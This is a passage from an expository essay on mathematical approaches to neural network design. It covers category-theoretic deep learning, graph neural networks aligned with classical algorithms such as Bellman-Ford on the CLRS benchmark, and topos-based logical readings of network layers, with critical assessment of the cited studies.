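The examples so far cover single linear layers and fixed functions. Most of a network is not linear, and its functions depend on weights that training changes. Gavranović and colleagues therefore move to a setting called Para. Its objects are sets, and an arrow from A to B is a pair (P, f), where P is a set of possible parameter values and f is a function from P × A to B. To compose it with an arrow (Q, g) from B to C, one applies the two functions in turn and keeps both sets of parameters:

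h(q, p, x) = g(q, f(p, x)).

For example, two layers that each multiply by a weight compose to h(v, w, x) = vwx.

Para also has arrows between arrows, which makes it a 2-category. These are reparameterisations. A reparameterisation from (P, f) to (P′, f′) is a function r from P′ to P such that

f′(p′, x) = f(r(p′), x).

Weight tying, which uses the same weight in several places, is the case where r makes copies. The copy map takes w to (w, w), so it turns vwx into w²x. With w = 3, an input of 2 gives 18. The two-pixel layer is also a reparameterisation. The function that takes (a, b) to (a, b, b, a) turns a layer with four free weights into one with two. Gavranović told Machine Learning Street Talk that r can express any relation between weights. For example, it could make one weight always twice another.

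### Recurrent networks as lax algebras

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one element at a time, using a small network called the cell to combine each element with a hidden state. The cell has the same weights at every step. In Para, such a cell is an algebra for the list endofunctor. Its carrier is the set S of hidden states, and its structure map consists of a starting state and a function from P × A × S to S. It differs from an ordinary fold only in that r₀ and r₁ depend on weights.

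The homomorphism equation for lists compares two computations. The first attaches an element a to a list t and runs the network on the result, with weights p. The second runs the network on t with weights p and then applies the cell to a, with weights q. These are different arrows in Para, because the first takes its parameters from P and the second from P × P. They agree once the copy map sets q equal to p. A square that holds only up to an arrow in one direction, such as the copy map here, is called lax.

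Gavranović and colleagues state their result for monads. Every suitable endofunctor generates a free monad, built by applying the endofunctor repeatedly until another application adds nothing new. The list endofunctor generates the monad that takes a set Z to the lists that end either normally or in an element of Z. An algebra for this monad processes a whole list, starting from any given state. The paper describes recurrent networks, recursive networks and similar designs as lax algebras for free monads of this kind, moved into Para.

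They prove that in any such lax algebra, the parameters come with one map that copies them and another that discards them. Copying and then discarding one copy must return the original. For sets and ordinary functions, the only copying map that meets this condition is plain duplication, so it follows from the definition that every step uses the same weights.

The account of unrolling is less complete. The paper checks directly that a cell generates the full network for lists, trees and several automata, but it only conjectures that lax algebras of an endofunctor always correspond to lax algebras of the free monad.

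### Where the theory is

The paper calls group action monads "formal theories of group actions", which algebras then execute on data. So in logicians' terms, the monad corresponds to the theory and its algebras to the models. Dudzik explained in the interview that the paper mostly works with the models because different sets of symbols can describe the same models, as with the two ways of stating the theory of groups.

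The monad for the two-pixel swap describes a narrow theory, with one operation for each element of a particular group and equations from that group's multiplication table. The theory of groups has a different monad, whose algebras are the groups themselves. The networks trained on S5 were similarly limited, since they learned about a single multiplication table.

In the pixel example, the models of the theory are the spaces of input and output images, and the layer is a map between them, not a model itself. A recurrent cell is a model, but of a theory that has operations and no equations. In both cases the network itself is not the theory, which is in the architecture and not in the weights. A two-pixel layer with random weights satisfies the swap equation as exactly as a trained one. By contrast, the group networks that Wu and colleagues studied became equivariant through training, and only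 approximately.

The framework does not determine which of the permitted functions training will select. Take a recurrent cell that starts from the state 0 and updates it by

s′ = w₁a + w₂s + w₃as,

where a is the next element of the list (0 or 1). For all values of the three weights, the network is a fold. It can still compute quite different things:

| w₁, w₂, w₃ | What the network computes | Result for 1, 0, 1 |
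|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, −2 | Parity | 0 |
| 1, 1, −1 | Whether there is any 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | The number of ones | 2 |

All three functions agree on lists with at most one 1. If the training examples are all of this kind, the product a·s is always 0, so the examples provide no information about w₃. It then stays at its random starting value unless weight decay shrinks it towards 0, in which case the network counts. The outcome depends on the data, the starting point and the optimiser, none of which the architecture determines.

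Being a fold doesn't make the network accurate on long lists either. Suppose training stops at w₃ = −1.9 instead of −2, and we round the final state to get the parity. The answers are right for lists with up to 29 ones. With 30 ones the state is 0.504, which rounds to 1, although the number of ones is even.

The constraint also weakens as the hidden state grows. If the state can store the entire list, any function of the list can be written as a fold followed by a final step that reads the answer from the state. Real networks have limited state size and precision, and for long lists much of the useful bias probably comes from these limits.

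Related work does use category theory to describe training. Crescenzi explains an approach in which each part of a network passes values forwards and gradients backwards, and the parts compose into a full training step. This describes each update exactly but doesn't predict where the updates lead. Predicting that would require results more like He and colleagues' proof that training on a group's table drives each unit to a single representation.

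Gavranović and colleagues hope that the framework will eventually let designers "specify the kinds of arguments the neural networks can use" to reach conclusions, and that this will make networks verifiable. Gavranović likewise asked in his talk what "logics/theories" a network uses. The paper contains no network that is guaranteed to be verifiable in this way. Its most concrete proposal is a network that can learn only well-typed functions, meaning functions whose outputs always have the right form. That would be useful for writing code, but well-typed code can still be wrong. For example, a function that is supposed to sort a list is well-typed even if it returns the list unsorted.

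### Objections and replies

The paper reports no experiments. Its evidence is that one set of definitions recovers known architectures, including convolutional, graph and recurrent networks. This shows that the definitions are broad enough, but not that they help anyone find a better network. Crescenzi describes an approach to training that has had a practical test. Its developers wrote a Python library and trained a classifier of handwritten digits, with accuracy comparable to that of ordinary tools. Dudzik, Veličković and others have run separate experiments on graph networks designed to match classical algorithms.

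In a comment on *Machine Learning Jobs for Category Theorists* (2024), a blog post about openings at his company, Gavranović wrote that researchers almost always try to teach networks algorithms or structures without first defining them rigorously. He suggested that this is a more basic gap in the existing experiments. This is a fair argument for having definitions, but it doesn't show that the categorical ones are right.

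How much the framework recovers also varies between architectures. Solving the equation for linear layers on a grid yields only convolutions. But self-attention is one of many functions that are equivariant under reordering, and the constraint doesn't explain why it works so much better than most of the others. Similarly, the algebra for recurrent cells only requires some function from P × A × S to S, and the designer must still find a good one. The paper says a later version of the theory should explain the choice of non-linear functions, which geometric deep learning usually ignores.

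The designer must also choose the category and the monad. The paper admits this and compares it to choosing a symmetry group in geometric deep learning, but choosing an endofunctor can be harder. Anyone can see that shifts matter for photographs, whereas choosing an endofunctor requires knowing what sort of computation the task needs, and nobody knows that for writing an essay or recognising a joke. The method should therefore work best on problems where we already have an algorithm, or at least a data type. *Categorical Construction of Logically Verifiable Neural Architectures* (August 2025) makes the related complaint that categorical deep learning is typically descriptive, and offers procedures that derive an architecture from a logical specification.

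Transformers raise a harder problem, because they learn a great deal of structure that nobody built in. Gavranović acknowledged in his talk that attention challenges the assumption that designers must supply the biases, and added that networks can learn some equivariances but not others. Veličković's reply to Machine Learning Street Talk was that transformers already have a strong symmetry built in. Once each token includes information about its position, reordering the tokens just reorders the outputs, and he thinks a plain network would need exponentially more data to learn this. (Language models that predict the next token also block each position from using later ones, which breaks the symmetry, so his point applies to the attention operation more than to the finished model.)

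Taco Cohen, a pioneer of geometric deep learning who also appeared in the interview, was more optimistic about what networks can learn by themselves. He thought a language model can learn to add long numbers if it is taught properly, though, like people, it will occasionally make mistakes such as forgetting a carry. He would build in only very general knowledge, such as symmetries, and let the network learn facts about light switches from data.

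### Carrying, and work since 2024

Dudzik took the opposite view of addition. He said language models learn patterns that usually work but are easy to trip up. In his example, a model is asked to add a long row of eights to a row of ones ending in a 2, as in 8888 + 1112, and correctly answers with a 1 followed by zeros. If one of the eights is changed to a 7, the carrying should stop at that digit, but the model often gives the same answer as before or another wrong one. He reported trying this on ChatGPT but gave no error rates, so this is only anecdotal evidence about the models of 2025.

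The error fits the noisy carry potential that Wen and colleagues later proposed for Qwen3-4B, because a row of columns that each add up to 9, with an 8 further along, has a potential just below 1. If they are right, such errors don't necessarily mean the model has learned only patterns.

Dudzik also gives carrying as an example of something that current architectures represent badly. In a counter made of wheels, the first wheel has the digits 0 to 9 and must turn the second by one place whenever it passes from 9 to 0. Neither the first wheel's position nor its change of position determines how far the second should turn, because a wheel that went from 9 to 0 may have turned forward 1 place, forward 11 or back 9.

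A counter that goes up to 99 links its two wheels, so it behaves differently from two separate wheels. Starting from 0, adding any number ten times returns both separate wheels to 0, while adding 1 repeatedly to the counter takes a hundred steps to return it to 0. Networks work with continuous quantities, and Dudzik said that the simplest continuous version of such a linkage appears in the Hopf fibration, which divides a three-dimensional sphere into circles linked in a way no simple product of spaces can reproduce. He presented this as a direction for research and described no working network.

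The interview also covered the obvious alternative of giving the model a calculator. Veličković said a tool is no help if the model can't predict the right inputs for it, and Dudzik added that calling one for every small sum inside a longer argument is inefficient. But Veličković also said that most of the scientific discoveries he knew of from language models came from systems that pair the model with a conventional algorithm. He expects future systems to use the network to translate a messy situation into an abstract form, and a more reliable component to do the computation. That component could come from a built-in bias, though he allowed that it might be a tool.

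Several groups have since built software on related ideas. *Categorical Construction of Logically Verifiable Neural Architectures* treats geometric and logical constraints as algebras for different monads in Para, with Lawvere theories supplying the logical ones. *Weaves, Wires, and Morphisms* (2026) aims to formalise and implement the algebra of deep learning. *NeSyCat* (2026) instead uses monads to define the meaning of logical formulas in systems that combine logic with neural networks, and *NeSyCat Torch* (2026) turns those definitions into tensor operations that compute truth values for a whole batch of examples at once. This is good evidence that monads can be practical to program with, but it does not test whether architectures chosen by their algebra learn better than others.

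According to *Category Theorists in AI* (2025), the categorical deep learning paper also changed the direction of Symbolica, the company where Gavranović and Lessard worked, and the investor Vinod Khosla then put in another $30 million. The founder hired several category theorists but was never fully convinced, and still wanted to pursue his earlier approach, which used hypergraphs.

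## Graph neural networks designed to match classical algorithms

Before the categorical deep learning paper, Dudzik and Veličković had studied whether a network learns an algorithm more easily when the network's structure matches the algorithm's. This question is narrower than the paper's, and experiments can answer it. They and others study it with graph neural networks, which take a graph (a set of nodes with edges between some of them) and keep a separate vector of numbers for each node. The researchers train these networks on tasks that have a known algorithm, such as sorting a list or finding the shortest route.

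### Two rounds of Bellman-Ford

The standard example is the Bellman-Ford algorithm, which finds the shortest distance from one town to every other. Take four towns, S, A, B and C, with one-way roads from S to A (2 km), S to B (7 km), A to B (3 km), A to C (8 km) and B to C (1 km). The algorithm starts with a distance of 0 for S and infinity for the other towns. In each round, every town u updates its distance d_u by

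d_u ← min(d_u, min over v of (d_v + w_vu)),

where v stands for any town with a road to u, and w_vu is the length of that road. All towns use the distances from the previous round.

| Town | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | ∞ | 0 + 2 = 2 | 2 |
| B | ∞ | min(∞, 0 + 7, ∞ + 3) = 7 | min(7, 0 + 7, 2 + 3) = 5 |
| C | ∞ | ∞ | min(∞, 2 + 8, 7 + 1) = 8 |

Two rounds find the best routes of at most two roads. The shortest route to C goes through A and B, so it takes a third round to find its length, 5 + 1 = 6.

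A graph neural network also works in rounds. In each round, node u replaces its vector x_u with

φ(x_u, ⊕ ψ(x_u, x_v)).

The message function ψ computes a message for each edge that leads to u. The aggregator ⊕ combines these messages regardless of their order, and the update function φ combines the result with the old vector. Usually ψ and φ are small trained networks, and ⊕ is a fixed operation such as a sum or a maximum.

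To run Bellman-Ford, x_u must hold the distance, ψ must add the length of the road, ⊕ must take the minimum, and φ must keep the smaller of the old and new distances. In round 2, B gets the messages 7 from S and 5 from A. The aggregator keeps 5, and φ replaces B's old distance of 7 with 5. The architecture already loops over the towns, roads and rounds, so if the aggregator is a minimum, the network only has to learn an addition and a comparison. A plain network that takes the whole map as one long list would also have to learn the loops.

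### Algorithmic alignment

Xu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Neural Networks Reason About?*, turned this comparison into a definition. Suppose a network has n trained modules, and that replacing them with the functions f₁, …, fₙ would make the network compute the target function. Let C(f) be the number of examples a module needs to learn f to within an error ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The network aligns with the target at level M if

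n · max C(fᵢ) ≤ M.

A small M means that every step is easy to learn. Xu and colleagues prove that about M examples are enough to train the whole network, but they assume that each module is trained separately, with the correct intermediate answers as labels. They acknowledge that such labels are not available in practice.

Their experiments nevertheless followed the predicted pattern when they trained whole networks on final answers. One task was to find the difference in value between the most and least valuable treasures in a set. A plain network got 9% of the test cases right, but all of them when the treasures were sorted by value first, because the task is then a single subtraction. In a shortest-path game with unknown costs, a graph network with four rounds reached 94% accuracy. Doubling the training data to 80,000 examples raised its accuracy by 23%, compared with 0.2% for a network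 that treats the objects as a set and never compares pairs.

Bellman-Ford needs seven rounds for that game, yet the network reached only 95% accuracy with seven rounds. Xu and colleagues attribute this to a faster version of the algorithm that also fits the architecture. Alignment can therefore predict that a network will learn a task without showing which of the matching algorithms it learns.

They also designed a network for deciding whether some subset of a set of numbers adds up to zero. It lists every subset, so it only has to learn to check one at a time. It reached 98%, much better than the other networks, but here the designers had supplied nearly all the algorithm.

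### The integral transform

Bellman-Ford is an example of dynamic programming, which solves a problem by solving smaller problems first and combining their answers. Dudzik and Veličković (2022), in *Graph Neural Networks are Dynamic Programmers*, thought that the claimed match between such algorithms and graph networks relied too heavily on this one example. They describe both with a single construction, the integral transform. It has four finite sets, for inputs (W), arguments (X), messages (Y) and outputs (Z), connected by three functions:

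W ← X → Y → Z.

Data on a set means a value for each of its elements. For town B in round 2, the transform works as follows:

1. The pullback copies each input to wherever a message needs it. The distances of S and A, 0 and 2, go to their roads to B, where they meet the road lengths 7 and 3. B's own distance, 7, meets a 0.
2. The argument pushforward combines the arguments of each message with an operation ⊗. Here ⊗ is addition, and the messages are 0 + 7 = 7, 2 + 3 = 5 and 7 + 0 = 7.
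3. The message pushforward combines the messages for each output with ⊕. Here ⊕ is the minimum, and the result is 5.

If ⊗ is multiplication and ⊕ is addition, the same three steps compute weighted sums of real numbers, the basic operation of neural networks. (A real graph network also applies a small trained network to each message.) In both cases ⊗ distributes over ⊕, and a set of values with two such operations is called a semiring. For shortest paths, the distributive law is

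a + min(b, c) = min(a + b, a + c).

This law makes the algorithm efficient. There are two routes to B, of 7 km and 5 km, and the road from B to C adds 1 km. Since 1 + min(7, 5) and min(1 + 7, 1 + 5) are both 6, the algorithm can discard the longer route to B before it computes the distance to C. Without the law, it might have to store every route to every town.

The match is only in how data flow through the computation, so it doesn't make training find addition and the minimum.

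The construction did lead to a new design, though. Some algorithms compute a value for each pair of nodes. Floyd-Warshall, for example, finds the shortest path between every two nodes by trying each third node as an intermediate stop. Graph networks that update both nodes and edges often use the same message for both, but in the integral transform each message can have only one destination. Dudzik and Veličković therefore added separate messages for triples of nodes, so that an edge can combine messages over all possible third nodes.

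### Messages in any order

In round 1 of the example, only S has a finite distance to pass on, but an ordinary graph network sends messages along all five roads. In many algorithms, most nodes have nothing new to send at most steps, so the network has to learn to leave them unchanged, which is surprisingly hard. In *Asynchronous Algorithmic Alignment with Cocycles*, Dudzik, von Glehn and colleagues (2023) looked for networks whose answers stay the same even when nodes send and process messages at different times.

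When a node in state s receives a message m, it moves to a new state m·s and produces an argument δ_m(s), which is what it passes on. Receiving m and then n should have the same effect as receiving the combined message n·m. This requires

δ_{n·m}(s) = δ_n(m·s) + δ_m(s),

and an empty message must produce nothing. Mathematicians call such a δ a 1-cocycle. The "+" stands for whatever operation combines arguments.

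Carrying in ordinary addition satisfies the equation. Suppose the state is the digit 7, a message is a number to add, and the argument is the number of carries. Adding 5 gives 12, so the digit becomes 2 with one carry. Adding 9 then gives 11, so the digit becomes 1 with another carry. Adding 14 at once gives 21, which is also the digit 1 with two carries. The node can compute the carry because it has both the old digit and the amount added.

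In Bellman-Ford, a town sends out its distance only when that distance gets shorter. If B receives a 7 km route and later a 5 km one, it sends 7 and then 5, and C keeps the smaller result. If B receives both together, it sends only 5, and C ends up with the same distance. Repeated messages don't change the result either, because the minimum of 5 and 5 is 5, whereas a sum would count the route twice.

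Dudzik and colleagues compared three designs, each of which tolerates more kinds of delay than the one before. The first adds up messages, and the second uses a maximum both to combine messages and to update nodes. The third also changes the message function so that a node can send messages before all its information has arrived. Across thirty algorithms, overall performance improved from the first design to the third. The second and third did much better than the first on Bellman-Ford, Floyd-Warshall and breadth-first search, which explores a graph outwards from a starting node.

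Earlier work had already found that maximums suit algorithmic tasks better than sums, which might explain the gap between the first two designs without the theory. The third design also satisfies its condition only approximately. An exact maximum in the message function gave gradients too sparse for easy training, so the researchers used a smooth substitute.

### The CLRS benchmark

Those thirty algorithms come from *The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark* (2022). CLRS stands for Cormen, Leiserson, Rivest and Stein, who wrote a standard textbook on algorithms. The thirty include sorting, searching, string matching and many graph algorithms. Networks train on problems with at most 16 items and are tested on problems with 64. Each training example gives the input, the output and a series of "hints", which record the intermediate states of the textbook algorithm. For insertion sort, the hints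 include the current order of the list and the positions the algorithm is working on.

A network trained with hints must predict the next intermediate state at every step, as well as the final answer. *SALSA-CLRS* (2023) lists several studies that cast doubt on whether training with hints helps.

In the benchmark's random graphs, each possible edge is present with a fixed probability, so going from 16 nodes in training to 64 in testing also gives each node about four times as many neighbours. *Towards Better Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Tasks* (2022) tested the two changes separately and found that, for some algorithms, generalizing to a different number of neighbours was difficult even when the graph size stayed the same.

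The usual score, the share of nodes labeled correctly, also overstates how well the networks solve whole problems. *Tackling GNARLy Problems* (2025) points out that a single wrong label can invalidate every path in a shortest-path solution. If a network labels 99% of nodes correctly and its errors are independent, it gets every label right on only about 53% of 64-node graphs.

In 2022, Dudzik and Veličković's messages for triples raised the average score on algorithms about edges from 35.03% to 39.08%, and on other algorithms from 35.37% to 36.33%. As the theory predicted, the gain was larger for algorithms about edges. But in a smaller comparison, the score on Floyd-Warshall itself rose only from 7.46% to 9.00%, so these early networks had not learned the algorithm.

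Averages are now far higher. *Richer Representations for Neural Algorithmic Reasoning via Auxiliary Reconstruction* (2026) reports 88.41% for a network that also learns to reconstruct hidden parts of the algorithm's state. FloydNet, which keeps a vector for every pair of items and updates it using the vectors that link the pair to each third item, has a published average of 96.64%, though ten of its thirty scores come from runs with hints. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (Mohsenvand, 2026) reports 97.04% without hints for networks trained on one algorithm each, and 97.20% for a single network trained on all thirty. These are the author's own figures from a preprint. A higher average of 97.98% depends on settings chosen separately for each task, some of them after seeing results.

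Both of these networks have the structure of Floyd-Warshall, which is good evidence for the practical claim about alignment. The evidence for category theory is weaker. Layers of the same shape are also central to protein structure prediction, so designers can arrive at them without category theory.

Mohsenvand's experiments with attention show that matching the flow of data isn't enough either. Attention gives each candidate a weight that falls smoothly as its score gets worse. If a route of length d gets a weight proportional to e^(−d), a 5 km route gets 88% of the weight against a single 7 km route, but only 7% against a hundred 7 km routes, so attention gets worse on larger inputs. Mohsenvand's layer instead keeps only the best candidate and the number of ties, which is close to the exact minimum in Bellman-Ford.

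This layer was trained to find the highest-priority item in sets of at most 16 items, and it was right on at least 99.95% of sets of up to 16,384 items. When a version was trained with a soft count, its accuracy fell to 42% at 4,096 items. But when Mohsenvand replaced the soft count with an exact one without changing the weights, accuracy rose to at least 99.96%. The network had already learned the right comparisons, so a low score on large inputs doesn't prove that a network failed to learn an algorithm.

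### Which algorithm the networks run

A high score doesn't prove that a network follows the algorithm it was trained on. In *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*, Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026) used hints to train the benchmark's standard network on insertion sort, which takes items one at a time and moves each left until it is in place. For 64 lists of 16 numbers, they decoded the network's intermediate activations as if they were its final answer. Half of the lists came out sorted by step 4, and 52 by step 10. Insertion sort needed at least 14 steps for every list.

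The network also predicted the hints poorly, although it was trained to predict them. It evidently sorted some other way, perhaps by comparing many items at once, since its graph connects every item to every other. The training curves cover only 1,000 steps, so longer training might have brought the network closer to the hints.

They then built a network that does follow insertion sort. It connects only neighbouring items, handles swaps separately from the bookkeeping, and rounds its state to one of a few discrete values after each step. After training on lists of 16 numbers, it sorted every test list of 64 and 128. Without extra supervision of the algorithm's inner loop, however, it failed even on lists of 16. The network therefore does carry out the intermediate steps, but the researchers built them in. Mohsenvand describes a similar case, an earlier network that learns its discrete states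 from hints. Without hints, its version of breadth-first search labels only 79% of nodes correctly in 64-node graphs.

In *MINAR*, He, Jenne and colleagues (2026) examined networks that had to find their own steps. They trained a two-layer graph network to predict shortest distances, with the minimum as its aggregator and a penalty that pushes unnecessary weights to zero. The training graphs had at most six nodes, while the test graphs had up to 200. Ten of the network's 18,240 connections, used alone, gave a slightly lower test error than the full network (0.0545 against 0.0578), and removing them raised the error to about 21,871. These ten are also the smallest set that could run two rounds of Bellman-Ford, as earlier theoretical work had predicted.

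This is among the clearest known cases of a network implementing an algorithm, but the architecture already supplied the minimum operation and the two rounds. The network did well on the test graphs after about 1,000 passes through the training data, and the penalty then reduced its working circuit from a much larger size to ten connections. By contrast, the network that grokked modular addition had to discard a memorised solution.

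The team then trained a network to also predict whether each node can be reached from the start. They expected it to learn breadth-first search. Instead, it multiplied its estimate of the distance by −0.2927, added 2.6463 and checked whether the result was positive, which classifies a node as reachable when the estimated distance is below about 9. Computing distances first is a valid way to decide reachability, but a fixed cutoff should fail for nodes that are far enough away. The network still got every test case right, so the team found the cutoff only by inspecting the network.

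For a larger network trained on seven algorithms from the benchmark, the team could find which connections matter but could not work out the steps the network carries out. Bellman-Ford, Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm and Prim's spanning-tree algorithm shared many connections, as expected, since all three use edge lengths. Test accuracy ranged from 98.25% for breadth-first search to 36.42% for depth-first search, so some of the seven circuits can't be correct algorithms.

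Mohsenvand could go further with a different task because the trained layers pass on only yes-or-no values, which makes each layer a finite table. The layers worked alongside a language model that read statements about families, and learned from answers alone to decide whether one person is another's ancestor. Using finite checks on the weights, Mohsenvand proved that all 23 layers that had learned the task answer correctly for any number of statements, provided that the language model reads each statement correctly and nobody is their own ancestor.

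## Formal theories attached to whole networks

Mohsenvand's proof concerns one task and one special kind of layer. Other researchers have looked for a connection between networks and formal theories, in the logician's sense of symbols and axioms, that holds for any task. Three such proposals differ in where they locate the theory. The first locates it mostly in an analyst's description of what each layer's activity means, and the second locates it in the architecture. In the third, a designer starts from a theory of logic and derives the architecture from it.

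### From a graph to a topos

*Topos and Stacks of Deep Neural Networks* (Belfiore and Bennequin, 2021) starts from the network's graph, whose nodes are the layers and whose edges are the connections between them. It turns this graph into a category whose arrows are paths through the layers. A running network is then a functor from this category to sets. The functor sends each layer to the set of its possible activities, and each connection to the function defined by the weights.

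A layer that gets input from two others needs both of their activities at once, so a separate function along each edge isn't enough. Belfiore and Bennequin therefore insert an extra node before the layer, and the set at that node consists of pairs of activities. They also unroll recurrent networks in time so that the graph has no loops.

The functors that treat these extra nodes correctly, together with the natural transformations between them, form a topos, a category that resembles the category of sets closely enough to have its own logic. For example, a network might have one unit in each of three layers: the input x, a hidden unit h = max(0, x) and an output y = max(0, h − 1). A proposition about this network consists of a set of activities for each layer, where every activity in one layer's set leads to an activity in the next layer's set. "The value is 0" is a proposition because 0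 leads to 0 at both steps.

| Input | Values at the three layers | "The value is 0" is true |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 0 | from the input layer on |
| −3 | −3, 0, 0 | from the hidden layer on |
| 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | at the output only |
| 2 | 2, 2, 1 | never |

This topos therefore has four truth values, where ordinary logic has two. The negation, "the value is not 0", counts as true at a layer only if the value is nonzero at that layer and at every later one. For the input 0.5, neither the proposition nor its negation is true at the input layer, so the law that one of them must be true does not hold. Belfiore and Bennequin think this suits neural networks, because a network's conclusion becomes more definite towards the output.

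The topos depends only on the graph, so a trained network and a network with the same layers but random weights are different objects in the same topos. A second functor sends each layer to the set of all possible weights from that layer onwards, and Belfiore and Bennequin describe gradient descent as a flow of natural transformations from this functor to itself. This description does not specify which weights training will reach.

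### A language for each layer

To include symmetries, Belfiore and Bennequin attach a further category to each layer, such as the group of shifts for a layer that processes photographs, and link the categories of neighbouring layers by functors. Mathematicians call this arrangement a stack. Each attached category has its own topos, so each layer has its own logic. If all the arrows in the attached category have inverses, as they do in a group, this logic is the ordinary one, in which "P or not P" holds for every proposition P.

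A layer's language consists of types, variables and propositions, with an interpretation of them in the layer's topos. Belfiore and Bennequin assume a language for each layer and translations between neighbouring layers, rather than deriving the languages from the network. They prove that formulas and their truth pass from later layers back to earlier ones if the linking functors satisfy a lifting condition. If the attached categories also have only invertible arrows, and the functors leave nothing out, formulas pass forwards as well. These are conditions on the categories the analyst has attached, and the theorem does not show that training produces them.

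To define the theory that a layer's activity expresses, the analyst sorts the layer's possible activities into classes and assigns each class a set of axioms in the layer's language. The theory is everything that follows from the axioms for the activity's class. Each training input also has a theory that the output should express, for example one with the axiom "the picture shows a cat". Belfiore and Bennequin say that a network has a "semantic functioning" if, for every training input and at every layer, the theory expressed by the activity agrees, after translation, with the one the output should express.

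Each of these theories describes a single input picture, so it changes whenever the picture changes. The group axioms, by contrast, hold for every group, and Newton's laws hold for every orbit.

The definition is also a very weak test, because it puts no limit on the classes or the axioms. If different inputs produce different activities at every layer, as they almost surely do in an untrained transformer, the analyst can put each activity in its own class and use the right answer for that input as the class's axiom. An untrained network can therefore pass this test, much as untrained Pythia models matched an algorithm under Sutter and colleagues' non-linear maps. Belfiore and Bennequin describe their text as partly an analysis of working networks and partly a "conjectural frame" for better ones. In their experiments, they used a stricter version in which each axiom must come from the activity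 of a single unit.

### Units that act as propositions

In *Logical Information Cells I*, Belfiore, Bennequin and Giraud (2021) trained small networks with one to three hidden layers. Their first task comes from a model of monkey neurons by the neurophysiologists Neromyliotis and Moschovakis. An eye (E), a hand (H) or both together (EH) move in some direction, and the network has to report which of the three moved and in what direction. Each of the 55 input units responds most strongly to a preferred direction, which can differ between E, H and EH. Of the four output units, two indicate which of the three moved and two give the sine and cosine of the direction.

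The researchers plotted each hidden unit's activity, which ranges from −1 to 1, against the direction of movement, with a separate curve for each condition. Some curves were almost flat at one extreme. Suppose unit A is near +1 for every eye movement and near −1 for every hand movement. If A is positive, the condition cannot be H, so it is E or EH. Suppose unit B is near +1 for every hand movement and near −1 whenever both move. If B is positive, the condition cannot be EH, so it is E or H. If A and B are both positive, the condition must be E.

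Belfiore and colleagues gave each unit a quarter of a point for every condition that one of its two signs excludes. Unit A excludes H when positive and E when negative, so it scores half a point. For a whole layer, they propose counting how many of the relevant propositions follow from all the units together, in the worst case over the inputs.

With a single hidden layer of 50 units, 35 could identify one condition, but only for some directions, so the layer needed many of them to cover the whole circle. The researchers then added a second hidden layer of 25 units. The activity of 23 of these translated into a proposition, and eight worked like A and B, excluding a condition whichever sign they had. With a third hidden layer, also of 25 units, 18 units in the last layer excluded at least one condition whichever sign they had. Seven of these were of the most informative kind, with one sign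 for a single condition and the opposite sign for the other two.

Deducing that E must hold requires an extra premise, that exactly one of the three conditions is true. Belfiore and colleagues reply that the network has learned this premise, because training penalised any mixture. Such training is a reason to expect outputs that satisfy the premise, but a network can produce those outputs without representing the rule that its answers exclude one another.

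### Bars on a line

In the second task, a red and a green bar lie on a line or a circle, and the network decides whether they are disjoint, they partly overlap, or one contains the other. Defining these relations formally requires the quantifiers "for all" and "there exists". For instance, the bars are disjoint if no point is both red and green. The networks had 55 input units for each colour and up to three hidden layers, of 55, 50 and 25 units.

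On the circle, units in the first hidden layer of a network with two hidden layers responded to waves in the position of each bar. Units in the second responded to waves in the difference between the positions, much as in networks that do modular addition. With three hidden layers, the waves disappeared, and the last layer had 15 units that separated disjoint bars from the rest and 10 that separated containment from the rest. No unit represented overlap without containment, the only answer left when the other two are false. Both networks had an error rate of around 1%, so the change of method could not have been detected from the outputs.

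In a version with bars of varying lengths and four possible answers, two units in the last layer were enough to settle every case.

| Unit 1 | Unit 25 | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| + | + | The red bar contains the green one |
| + | − | The bars merely overlap |
| − | + | The bars are disjoint |
| − | − | The green bar contains the red one |

This result is elegant, but it amounts to a two-bit code for four answers. A unit that saturates at +1 or −1 depending only on the answer must sort the answers into two groups, and each group amounts to a proposition such as "disjoint, or green contains red". Belfiore and colleagues found that every proposition a single unit could decide was a combination of the four answers. The quantifiers over points of the line therefore appear in the analyst's definitions of the answers, and there is little sign of them in the units.

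Belfiore and colleagues also report that, for the groups of three units that can settle every case, applying the units' weights to the table of their propositions recovers the classification. This is useful evidence because a later layer might not use a unit that looks informative. Copying the activities of such units from one input to another would test more directly whether the output depends on them as the propositions predict.

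### How much depended on the set-up

Belfiore and colleagues report that these units disappear easily. In the task about movements, when they doubled the second hidden layer from 25 to 50 units, only five of the 50 excluded a condition at either sign. In another variant, they replaced the two output units for the condition, where E, H and EH form an equilateral triangle, with a single unit meant to output −1, 0 or 1. The network still classified well, but no group of units was enough to deduce the condition. In the task about bars, they repeated cases where the two bars coincide exactly until these were as common as the others. The network's accuracy was good, but it lost most of its logical behaviour.

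They conclude that, for a similar number of weights, extra depth favours such units and extra width works against them. They report 5,450 weights for the wide network and 4,725 for the deep one, but a list of layer sizes in the same paper gives the deep network layers of 55, 50 and 25 units, which would mean 7,125 weights. They also left the variability of their counts for a later study. The observation that networks can do these tasks equally well with and without such units is better supported than the explanation in terms of depth.

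The choice of language matters too. In the first version of the task about bars, the red bar was always the longer one. When the researchers swapped the colours after training, the network's error rate was about 12%. Units that had seemed to detect places with one colour but not the other now responded to the opposite colours, because they had been comparing the long bar with the short one. A description in terms of colour and one in terms of length both fitted the training data perfectly, so the researchers needed new inputs to tell which to use.

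Belfiore and colleagues acknowledge that their findings depend on the data, the network, its loss function, and the propositions they chose to look for. Training determines which units saturate for which inputs, but the analyst supplies the language in which a saturated unit is an axiom and the rules for deducing anything from it.

### An architecture as a theory

Pugh and colleagues build the theory into the architecture, so nobody has to interpret the network's activity. They use coherent logic, in which an axiom has the form "if φ, then ψ", and φ and ψ may use only "and", "or", "there exists", "true" and "false".

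Take a network with two inputs and one output,

y = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b).

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so suppose that each number has 8 bits and that there are 256 different numbers. Pugh and colleagues build the theory out of categories, but in symbols it amounts to this:

- a type R of numbers, with a name for each of the 256 numbers, and axioms which state that everything in R is one of them and that no two are equal;
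- operations for addition, multiplication and max(0, x), with axioms that give their complete tables;
- three further constants, w₁, w₂ and b, with no axioms about their values.

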